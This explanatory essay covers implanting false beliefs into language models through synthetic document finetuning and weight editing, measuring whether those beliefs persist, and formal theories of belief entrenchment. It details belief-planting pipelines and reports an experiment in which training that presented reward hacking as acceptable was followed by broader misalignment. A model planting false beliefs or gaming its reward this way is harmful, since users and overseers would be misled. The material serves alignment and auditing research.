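# Predicting whether beliefs written into a language model's weights persist or unravel

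## What it means to write a belief into a model's weights

A developer can train a language model to act as if a chosen statement were true, even when the statement is false and the model previously gave the right answer. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and the belief it puts there is called an implant. Some implants last, while others give way to the displaced belief (the one the model held before) under questioning or after a little more training. One possible predictor of whether an implant will last is entrenchment, roughly the number of other beliefs that depend on a proposition. For example, if cakes bake at 450°F, a few recipes and oven manuals are wrong, but if gravity follows an inverse cube law, most of astronomy is wrong. A natural guess is that the gravity implant will be harder to keep in place, and experiments can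 test this.

Implanted beliefs have several uses. A false belief can serve as bait in a honeypot, a situation researchers set up to expose a misaligned model. Another use is unlearning, which replaces a model's accurate knowledge of a dangerous topic, such as how to make ricin, with plausible falsehoods. A more ordinary use is to correct a mistake or update an outdated fact without retraining the whole model. Researchers who study misalignment also plant false beliefs in models, for example to test whether an auditing method can find them.

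### Weights and finetuning

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights are billions of numbers in large matrices. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. Changing one belief is a technical problem because no single weight stands for "cakes bake at 350°F", and the weights that matter for baking also serve other purposes.

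Finetuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common variant that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and the rank r is small. The layer then computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and r = 64, LoRA trains about one million new numbers and freezes the original 67 million.

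### Belief as consistent behaviour

Whether language models believe anything is contested, so researchers who implant beliefs mostly define belief by behaviour. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) loosely defines believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and concedes that models may not have beliefs in any meaningful sense. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) also counts a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does. Repeating the fact is not enough on this definition, so a model that answers "450°F" to a direct question but writes smart-oven software with a default of 350°F at best partly believes the 450°F figure. Belief therefore comes in degrees, and whether an implant "worked" depends on the contexts tested.

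*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to doubt that a model has a single set of beliefs to change. First, the model may be an agent simulator. It learned from text by a vast number of authors, and it may infer what sort of author is writing and continue as that author would. The beliefs would then belong to the simulated authors, and a person editing the model would not know whose belief had changed. Second, the model may be more like a database of what people have written, with no aim of keeping its contents true or consistent. Training chat models on human feedback counts against both views, because it rewards truthful, consistent answers and so pushes a model towards one worldview, though nobody knows how far.

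The behavioural definition is usable either way, since it depends only on what the model does. But the doubts matter again when an implant fails. Hase and colleagues point out that if an edit does not carry over to new contexts, the editing method may be weak, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training data instead of holding a consistent view. An experimenter who wants to attribute the failure to entrenchment has to address these explanations too. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, after training on documents about inverse cube gravity, used the false law to solve physics problems but picked the true one when given descriptions of both to compare. A well-entrenched belief could be reasserting itself, or the model could equally be playing one role in a physics exercise and another when asked to judge what is true.

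*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that researchers cannot assume a finetuned model believes what they meant it to believe. They have to check, using much the same imperfect methods they would use on a model that had not been finetuned.

### Synthetic document finetuning, step by step

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) imitates pretraining. It trains the model on thousands of documents of the kind that would exist if the statement were true, instead of drilling it on a question and its new answer. Wang and colleagues described the pipeline in April 2025, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues refined it that October in *Believe It or Not*. For the cake example, the pipeline works as follows.

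1. The researchers start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F. It includes background, supporting reasons and some consequences. In the version by Wang and colleagues, they also derive a short list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
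3. The model expands each type into specific ideas: a syllabus for apprentice pastry chefs, say.
4. It writes several full documents for each idea, about 500 tokens apiece.
5. It then criticises and rewrites each document, mainly to remove anything that clashes with the universe context.
6. The researchers put the same short tag at the head of every document and mask it, which means that the training algorithm ignores the model's predictions of the tag itself.
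7. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
8. They finetune the target model on the mixture, with next-token prediction as in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues write the universe context partly to settle questions that a bare claim leaves open, so that the documents agree with one another. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it at 365 days. An SDF implant therefore includes some of the claim's consequences. This matters for any test of entrenchment, because when the finetuned model later gives the right answer about a consequence, it may have inferred the answer or learned it directly from the documents.

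Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the draft documents raised belief substantially, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted the story. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. This still suggests that consistency is what matters, and Slocum and colleagues tested that more directly. They took poor documents, full of contradictions, vague statements and leftover placeholders, and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context helped a good deal, as did stating the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no difference, so SDF seems to depend more on repeating a claim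 coherently than on citing an authority for it.

The tag and the web pages address a different problem, which is that the finetuned model otherwise keeps bringing up the implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that an advisory committee of the US drug regulator had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy, the model's answer mentioned Relyvrio. Almost every training document had been about the drug, so the model had learned to expect text to mention it. With the masked tag as a cue, the model learns to produce such documents after the tag and still absorbs their content. The web pages keep its output normal the rest of the time.

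For each implant, Slocum and colleagues trained a model, usually Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web documents, using LoRA adapters of rank 64. The synthetic documents total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per implant to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models typically began to show the implanted belief after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in the least plausible claims kept strengthening with more. OpenAI's finetuning service accepted only conversations, so Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's models with the tag as the user's message and the document as the reply. This implanted the beliefs more strongly but did more damage to the models' other abilities.

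The method does not require the statement to be false. Anthropic also trains Claude on synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave.

### Editing the weights directly, and not editing them at all

Mechanistic editing changes selected weights in a model without training it on documents. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (the Space Needle, is located in, Seattle) and edits the weights so that the subject leads to a new object. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where the model recalls a fact, they first scrambled the subject's name with noise so that the model lost the answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that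 mattered most included those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where most of the effect came from components called feed-forward modules.

ROME treats one matrix W in such a module as a memory. The subject produces a vector k, the key, and the product Wk is the value, a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method computes the key k\* for "Space Needle" and searches for a value v\* that makes the model say "Paris". It then replaces W with

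Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces (the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia) and Λ is the remaining error v\* − Wk\*, scaled so that Ŵk\* comes out exactly equal to v\*. Among all the matrices that satisfy this condition, Ŵ is the one that disturbs the other stored associations least.

Later methods also treat the subject as a key and the new object as its value. MEMIT writes many associations at once. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and restricts the change to directions that leave the module's output on a large body of reference text unchanged. Mathematically, these edits resemble a LoRA adapter, since both add a low-rank matrix to W. SDF trains that matrix to help predict 40,000 varied documents, whereas ROME solves for one association, using an equation with no term for that association's implications.

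That makes complicated claims hard to write in. Slocum and colleagues had to cut each universe context into single sentences and recast every one as a swap of objects, such as 350°F for 450°F after "the optimal temperature for cake baking is". Some sentences were hard to convert. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is compact but doesn't identify the amendment, and when the missing context is added, the key no longer represents the subject cleanly. Hase and colleagues raise the related complaint that edits in general come with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, which people rely on to decide what a new claim means and how much else to revise.

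The remaining option is to state the claim in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't implant a belief in the sense used above, but it is a useful baseline because the model's original belief is certainly still in the weights. To make the baseline strong, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective.

Later work by Sutradhar and Roger makes the distinction between beliefs in the weights and claims in the prompt less clear. SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts, so they trained a single model on documents covering up to ten thousand false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated its fact. The model learned to treat a new claim in that prompt much as it treats its own knowledge, but when challenged it held to such claims less firmly than a model trained specifically on them.

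### Four classes of fact and two running examples

Claims differ in how much they conflict with what a model already believes. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false facts into four classes, and Sutradhar and Roger use the same classes. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Class | Example of an implant | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
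| Before knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the actual event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

An implant about events after the cutoff has no specific existing belief to displace, so its survival is little evidence about entrenchment. The other three classes do involve a conflict, but the researchers separated them by plausibility, as a rough guide to how hard each claim would be to implant, rather than by counting dependents, the beliefs that would have to change if a given proposition were false. Claims in the same class can therefore have very different numbers of dependents. The egregious class includes the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in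 different places, which would require changing nearly every other belief, and the claim that New Zealand has a third main island, which would mostly require changing beliefs about geography.

The claims that cakes should be baked at 450°F and that gravity follows an inverse cube law are also in the egregious class, and both appear in the experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Slocum and colleagues. In the later study, the cake implant also includes using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and adding olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter, so its results reflect several pieces of bad advice, not just the oven temperature. The gravity implant changes one exponent, from F = Gm₁m₂/r² to F = Gm₁m₂/r³, and credits the new formula to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Doubling the distance between two bodies would then cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter,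 and a planet nudged off a circular orbit would spiral into its star or away from it. If the gravity implant unravels and the cake implant persists, their shared class can't explain the difference. The number of beliefs that depend on each claim might, but a single pair of cases can't rule out that one claim was slightly less plausible to the model from the start.

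## How to tell whether an implanted belief has survived

An implanted belief can hold up in one situation and fail in another, so any claim that it survived has to specify the situation. For example, the gravity implant held up when Slocum and colleagues gave the model physics problems to solve, but failed when they asked it to critique a text that stated the law.

### Five kinds of survival

| Kind of survival | What the researchers change | What survival looks like for the cake implant |
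|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The form of the question | The model gives 450°F whether the question is open, multiple-choice or in another language |
| Indirect use | The task, which never mentions the claim | An estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs assumes ovens that run at 450°F |
| Longer reasoning | How long the model thinks before it answers | The model still settles on 450°F after 30 steps of critical reasoning |
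| Challenge or evidence | What else is in the conversation | The model keeps to 450°F after a user objects or a web search returns the usual advice |
| Later training | The weights | The model still says 450°F after training on something else |

Rewording the question is the least demanding test, because the new wording still names the subject and could trigger a memorised reply. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues placed their questions among up to ten unrelated, provocative clauses, and also asked them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English. Beliefs implanted with SDF survived both tests. Indirect use is a harder test, because the model has to bring in the claim without being asked about it and work out what follows from it.

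To test longer reasoning, the same researchers used Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering. They asked for more steps or deeper analysis, told it to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. They compared the final answers and searched each chain of reasoning for points where the model switched from one belief to the other. Extra reasoning made little difference, but the model only repeated itself past about 1,200 tokens, so the result holds only up to that length. They suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they already believe.

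Researchers can challenge an implanted belief with anything from bare pressure to real evidence. In the push-back test that Sutradhar and Roger use, a user first asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite, without quoting any. A web search that returns a full account of the true facts is a much stronger test, but it needs a control. Some models accept almost any authoritative text they see, so researchers should also give an unmodified model equally authoritative evidence for the false claim. If that model also changes its answer, the finetuned model's reversal is weak evidence that it held the implanted belief loosely.

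After training a model further, researchers can check whether it still expresses the implanted belief. They can also check whether the belief, while it lasts, influences what the model learns next the way a real belief would.

### Reversion, confusion and new errors

When an implant fails, the model may revert to the displaced belief, so that the cake model gives 350°F again. It may also mix the two answers, for instance by naming the inverse square law and then writing r³ in the formula. Or it may make a new error that matches neither, such as 400°F. If an implant fails because many other beliefs still imply the old one, reversion is the expected failure. Mixed answers and new errors fit better with training that damaged the old belief without properly establishing the new one.

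A displaced belief is suppressed if it is still in the weights and the right prompt or a little training could bring it back. It is erased if nothing of it is left to bring back. Behaviour alone rarely shows which has happened. A model that keeps agreeing with the implant may not have been given the prompt that would revive the old answer. A return to the old answer doesn't prove suppression either, because the model may have worked it out afresh. For example, a model could derive the inverse square law again after training had removed every trace of it, provided the model still knew how the planets' orbital periods vary with their distance from the sun, but it would have no similarly short way to work out 350°F.

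The old answer can also remain in the model as information about what other people think. In one chain of reasoning from the cake experiments, Qwen described 350°F as common advice but still concluded that 450°F is best.

Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that an old association can persist even when a new belief seems to have been implanted successfully. Their experiment concerned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix the flaws. Afterwards the model expressed this view in direct answers and related tasks, and kept to it in debates.

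They then trained the model further on coding problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded it for cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned more broadly, but telling them in the prompt during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. If the documents had changed the model's view of cheating as deeply as the belief tests suggested, they should also have prevented the broader misalignment. Instead, the models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an index of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents.

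In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did steer the later training as intended. Jose and Stastny take this to mean that SDF adds new associations more reliably than it overrides existing ones. However, they implanted a value judgement, and a false factual belief may behave differently.

### How a judge model produces the belief rate

Most published figures depend on a judge, a second language model that reads the responses. Slocum and colleagues give Claude 4 Sonnet the question, the response and two accounts of the world, one in which the implanted belief is true and one in which it is false. For open questions, the judge labels the response as agreeing with the first account, agreeing with the second, or ambiguous. The belief rate is the share of responses that agree with the implanted belief, but researchers differ on which responses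 to count in the total.

Slocum and colleagues exclude ambiguous responses. If F responses agree with the implant, T agree with the displaced belief and A are ambiguous, they report F/(F + T). A stricter rule would report F/(F + T + A). In an invented example with 100 responses per model, the cake model gives 60 that agree with the implant, 20 that agree with the displaced belief and 20 that are ambiguous. The gravity model gives 30, 10 and 60. Both implants score 75% under the first rule, but under the stricter rule the cake implant scores 60% and the gravity implant 30%.

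The excluded responses differ systematically from the rest. The judge's instructions reserve the ambiguous label for answers that are vague, mix the two accounts, or contain invented details matching neither. The figure therefore leaves out most confusion and new errors, and mainly compares how often the model gives the implanted account with how often it reverts to the original one. Excluding refusals has a similar effect. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the knowledge cutoff, the finetuned model declined to answer 20% of the time and the original model 50%, so the two belief rates cover different shares of the questions.

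The judge's instructions also differ between tests. For practical tasks, a generic answer that fits either account counts as ambiguous and is left out of the score. For questions about consequences, the judge is told which account is false, and generally counts an answer that never mentions the false claim as agreeing with the true account. An implanted belief may therefore score lower on consequences than on practical tasks partly because noncommittal answers count against it only on the consequence questions.

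Sutradhar and Roger use a stricter belief rate for their models, which receive the claim in the prompt. They divide by all pairs of facts and questions, and they count a response as a failure if it cites the prompt as the source of the claim, even in its private reasoning. The choice of rule can reverse the conclusion about whether a model believes the claim. Qwen3.6-27B, one of their larger models, acted on the false facts about 90% of the time, but the rate was at most 20% when responses that cited the prompt counted as failures.

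They also tried rewarding a model directly for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. A high score on a measure of belief is weaker evidence of belief once researchers have trained the model to score well on it, which is one reason these two also looked at the model's internal activity.

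### Pretending and salience

A model that is only pretending can pass many of these tests. Slocum and colleagues put a false account in the prompt of an ordinary model and told it to pretend the account was true. The model scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then gave both this model and an SDF model situations in which a wrong answer would cause harm. For subtle falsehoods and false accounts of events before the cutoff, the pretending model agreed with the claim far less often than the SDF model did. This test relies on models dropping a pretence once it becomes harmful, which they may not always do.

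Slocum and colleagues also finetuned a model on conversations that agreed with a false account. Each conversation began with an instruction saying that the account was false and that the model must pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the account. Labelling the training material as false had weakened only the egregious implants, so the instruction to pretend seems to have prevented the belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful behaviour. With documents instead of conversations, the instruction blocked egregious implants but only weakened the others. A fair test of belief should therefore leave out any instruction or tag that came with the claim in training.

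Salience, the tendency to bring up a subject, is also easy to mistake for belief. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been finetuned on something false and asked them to identify it. In another version, they told the models that it was something true. The models named the implant about equally often in both cases, so their answers reflected how prominent the subject had become, whether or not they believed the claim. The masked tag and web pages, which make models bring up the subject less often, had little effect on belief.

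*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models at the safety organisation Apollo Research recalled an implant when asked directly but didn't use it in tasks. The researchers dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, to make the implant show up more often. When a model leaves the implant out of a task, researchers need to check whether it relied on the displaced belief or just never brought up the subject. A judge that counts silence as agreement with the truth can't distinguish these cases.

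### What truth probes can show

Researchers can also look for signs of belief inside the model with a truth probe. This is a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a statement. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements about categories, such as whether a name refers to a company or a plant. They then applied it to answers about the implanted subjects, and counted an implant as successful when the probe classified the implanted belief as true and the belief it replaced as false.

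SDF implants scored well on a standard truth probe, except in the egregious class. But claims in a persuasive prompt also scored well, and the model often gives those up under pressure. A belief can therefore score well on the probe and still be shallow.

Role-play produced a different result. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and tested them on statements that the figures would have believed but that are now known to be false. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. After finetuning on 300 answers in each character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But the probe's score for the figures' false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When challenged, the model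 defended those beliefs just 14% of the time.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found little change from prompting, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores for prompts in the earlier study. The results may differ because the persuasive prompts asserted a claim as fact, while the role-play prompts assigned a character who would have believed it. Sturgeon and colleagues also note that the probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than belief.

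The adversarial probes of Slocum and colleagues are a stricter test because they can use any consistent difference between implants and true statements that a linear classifier can find, not just a lack of broad resemblance. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They included the true implants so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising facts learned from synthetic documents. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probes missed all the false implants about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it, but detected most of the other false implants.

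Training documents can leave other traces in a model besides disbelief, so a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves what it was taught. When Slocum and colleagues broke one of these probes down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting their style. When the researchers left the true implants out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false implants about events before the cutoff, presumably because it could now use signs of synthetic text as well.

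Failure to detect an implant also doesn't prove that the model believes it. These probes find only linear differences, and the implants they missed most consistently were about events after the cutoff, where the model had no specific belief to replace.

### What a prediction has to name

"Entrenched beliefs are hard to overwrite" is too vague to test. A testable prediction has to specify the implanted belief, including any consequences that the training documents spell out. It also has to specify the belief being displaced, because other beliefs that depend on it might undo the implant. Finally, it needs a test, a threshold for success, and a rule for handling ambiguous answers and refusals.

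For example, one could predict that after the same training on 40,000 documents per implant, at least 60% of all responses to questions about consequences will agree with the cake implant and at most 30% with the gravity implant, counting ambiguous answers and refusals as failures. One would also have to predict that most of the gravity model's failures will be reversions to the inverse square law in order to attribute the gravity implant's lower rate to entrenchment in particular.

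## Entrenchment in the formal theory of belief change

So far, entrenchment has meant roughly the number of beliefs that depend on a proposition. The word has a more exact meaning in AGM, the theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded in 1985. They asked how a perfectly logical agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. Formal entrenchment is the ordering that determines which beliefs the agent gives up first, and it can rank two beliefs the opposite way from a count of their dependents.

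### Belief sets and how they change

The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, called a belief set. K is closed under logical consequence, so it already contains everything that its members imply. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all the consequences of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* distinguishes three operations on such a set:

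- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

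To start believing that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the agent first gives up the belief that they shouldn't, then adds the new belief and its consequences. Implanting a belief corresponds to revision, and unlearning a fact without replacing it corresponds to contraction.

Contraction is the difficult step, because logic alone rarely determines which beliefs to give up. Suppose an astronomer in 1840 believes Newton's law of gravity and believes that no planet lies beyond Uranus. Together these beliefs imply a path for Uranus, but observations show the planet off that path. The astronomer has to give up at least one of the beliefs to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which. Astronomers kept the law, looked for another planet, and found Neptune in 1846.

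### The five postulates and the contraction rule

Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1988 using an ordering of sentences to make such choices. Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", p < q for "p is strictly less entrenched than q", and p ⊢ q for "p implies q". The ordering must satisfy five postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | Comparisons carry over from pair to pair |
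| Dominance | If p ⊢ q, then p ≤ q | A belief is never more entrenched than something it implies |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | "p and q" is at least as entrenched as the weaker of the two |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p is not in K if and only if p ≤ q for every q | Sentences the agent doesn't believe rank lowest |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths rank highest |

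Dominance holds because an agent that gives up q must also give up any p that implies q, or q would follow from p again. Giving up q therefore can't be easier than giving up p. Conjunctiveness holds for a similar reason, since an agent can stop believing "p and q" by giving up just one of them.

A further rule turns the ordering into a contraction:

q stays in K ÷ p if and only if q is in K, and either p < (p ∨ q) or p is a logical truth.

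The last clause covers a limiting case, in which the agent can't give up p and so changes nothing. The condition p < (p ∨ q) means that the agent would give up p more readily than it would accept that p and q are both false, since that is the only case in which "p or q" is false. In other words, q is still true in all the most plausible situations where p is false.

The "or" in this rule has an odd side effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, but gives up the belief that she had a child when a friend explains that the book is a novel. Under the rule, the reader still keeps the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", because joining that sentence to "she had a child" with "or" produces a logical truth. When a reliable source later reports that she had a child, the reader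 believes again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

A simpler rule, severe withdrawal, drops the "or" and keeps q only if p < q. But under this rule, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them means giving up the other too, even if they are unrelated. For example, suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Either giving up the first belief would make her give up the second, or giving up the second would make her give up the first. In model editing terms, severe withdrawal has poor locality.

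### Why the ordering is not a count of dependents

The informal idea behind entrenchment resembles a count of how many other beliefs depend on a given belief. Gärdenfors wanted agents to keep the beliefs that are most useful in inquiry, and so generally to keep laws of nature over single facts, because laws explain more. Dominance limits this preference by requiring each consequence of a law to be at least as entrenched as the law itself, since the law is false if any of its consequences is false.

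In Wolfgang Spohn's theory, a ranking function κ gives each world a number for how surprising it would be if that world were the actual one. Rank 0 means unsurprising, and at least one world has it. An impossible world has rank ∞. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, define an agent as believing p with firmness n if κ(p) = 0 and κ(¬p) = n. Ordering beliefs by firmness gives an entrenchment ordering.

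Let g be the inverse square law of gravity together with the laws of motion, and let o be the belief that a planet nudged slightly off a circular orbit stays close to that orbit. Then g implies o. Suppose the ranks are as follows.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| g and o are both true | 0 |
| g is false, o is true | 1 |
| g and o are both false | 3 |
| g is true, o is false | ∞ |

A belief's firmness is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false, which is 1 for g and 3 for o. To give up a belief, the agent adds the most plausible worlds in which it is false to those with rank 0, and keeps only the beliefs that are true in all of them. The agent can therefore give up g and keep o, because o is true in the added world with rank 1. But if it gives up o it also loses g, because g is false in the added world with rank 3. The law g would still have firmness 1 if it implied a thousand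 more beliefs as firm as o. Similarly, when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, physicists gave up the exact inverse square law and kept what they knew about the planets' orbits.

An implant, however, replaces the old law with a particular rival, which may contradict beliefs that could have survived the loss of g alone. Let c be the inverse cube law, again combined with the laws of motion. Because c implies that o is false, it can be true only in worlds with rank 3 or higher, so the agent believes "not c" with a firmness of at least 3. By dominance, "not c" is always at least as entrenched as any belief that rules out c on its own. The agent may therefore resist the implant much more strongly than it holds the displaced belief, whose firmness here is only 1.

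This gives some support to the guess that the gravity implant will be harder to keep in place than the cake implant, but only because of how firm the contradicted beliefs are. The firmest belief that c contradicts sets the minimum resistance, so a thousand contradicted beliefs with firmness 3 set the same minimum as one. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, treat ranks as orders of magnitude, so that a sentence with rank n has a probability of about εⁿ for some tiny ε. When probabilities are added, the rank of the sum is just the lowest of their ranks, and Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge that many small probabilities therefore never accumulate into a strong argument. The number of contradicted beliefs would matter only if they acted as separate pieces of evidence against c. Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that pooling reasons in this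 way requires assuming that they are independent given the conclusion. Beliefs about the orbits of eight planets hardly meet that condition if a model derived them all from the same law.

Ranks also make entrenchment hard to separate from prior plausibility. If an agent disbelieves c, the firmness of its belief in "not c" is the rank of c, which is how implausible the agent found c before it was implanted. A finding that implausible implants unravel more often would therefore be consistent with the formal theory but would not be evidence that the number of dependents matters.

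Someone who thinks a central law should be more entrenched than its consequences could instead reject some of the postulates. In *Problems with formal models of epistemic entrenchment as applied to scientific theories*, Klee takes entrenchment to rank propositions by theoretical importance and argues that, on that reading, three of the suggested postulates give bizarre results. Importance in this sense is closer to dependence or centrality, which need their own measures.

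### The circularity objection

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott describes one belief as more entrenched than another if and only if the agent, on learning that they aren't both true, would keep the first and give up the second. The more entrenched belief therefore survives by definition. If the gravity implant unravels and the cake implant persists, a researcher can always conclude that the inverse square law was more entrenched, but this only restates the result.

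Whenever an agent's contractions satisfy AGM's eight postulates for contraction, some entrenchment ordering reproduces them exactly, so an ordering can always be assigned after the fact. But the theory gives little help in finding the ordering beforehand. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, list this among the obstacles to using the theory in practice, because it requires an entrenchment ordering or something equivalent but offers limited guidance on obtaining one from users, data or experts.

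One reply comes from economics, where "revealed preference" means inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Rott (2016), in *Belief contraction in the context of the general theory of rational choice*, uses the same idea to prove AGM's main theorems. Preferences inferred from some choices can still be used to predict others, because the choices have to be consistent. If a model gives up A to keep B, and gives up B to keep C, it should also give up A to keep C. A researcher could therefore infer an ordering from conflicts posed in prompts and use it to predict which implants survive finetuning. That prediction could fail, so it isn't circular. But a success would only show that the two kinds of retraction are related, without explaining why the model holds some beliefs more firmly.

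Goldszmidt and Pearl instead compute the ordering from if-then rules, not from revisions. Each rule has a strength, and every world gets the lowest rank that the rules allow. In their example, the only rule has strength 4 and says that if Mary goes to a party, Bill stays at home. The worlds in which both attend then get rank 5, and all the others get rank 0. Before the agent has revised anything, these ranks already determine what it would give up. However, someone has to supply the rules and their strengths, and a language model doesn't come with such a list.

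A researcher could also measure some property of the displaced belief before training, such as how many other beliefs depend on it, and test whether that property predicts survival. This is the most direct answer to the objection. But a count of dependents isn't formal entrenchment, so AGM's theorems provide no reason to expect it to predict survival, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

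Whatever the measure, checking what a model believes before training isn't enough. Friedman and Halpern point out that a belief set doesn't determine its ordering. Two agents may both believe p and q, yet on learning that one of these is false, one may keep p and the other q. Similarly, two models that both answer "350°F" and "inverse square" can differ in how readily they would give up either answer. The ordering does, however, determine the belief set. Booth explains in *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* that an agent's beliefs are all the sentences that rank above a contradiction.

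### When the more entrenched belief goes

Gärdenfors and Makinson summarised their approach as giving up the least entrenched beliefs. Rott proved that this summary is wrong even for their own construction. His proof uses abstract letters, but the cake example illustrates the same point.

| Professional bakers know the right temperature | The right temperature is 450°F | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0 |
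| False | False | 1 |
| True | True | 2 |
| False | True | 3 |

The agent initially believes, with firmness 1, that bakers know the right temperature. It also believes that if they do, the temperature isn't 450°F. This second belief is false only in the world with rank 2, so it has firmness 2. Together the two beliefs imply that the temperature isn't 450°F. The agent then learns that it is 450°F. The most plausible world in which that is true has rank 2, and in that world bakers do know the right temperature. The agent therefore keeps the belief with firmness 1 and drops the one with firmness 2.

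The summary does hold if the agent learns only that two beliefs aren't both true, but in this example it learned something stronger. The example also resembles the documents that Slocum and colleagues used, which describe professional bakers setting their ovens to 450°F and so leave the bakers' expertise intact. How firmly a model holds each belief on its own can't predict such an outcome, because the outcome depends on which combinations of beliefs the model finds plausible.

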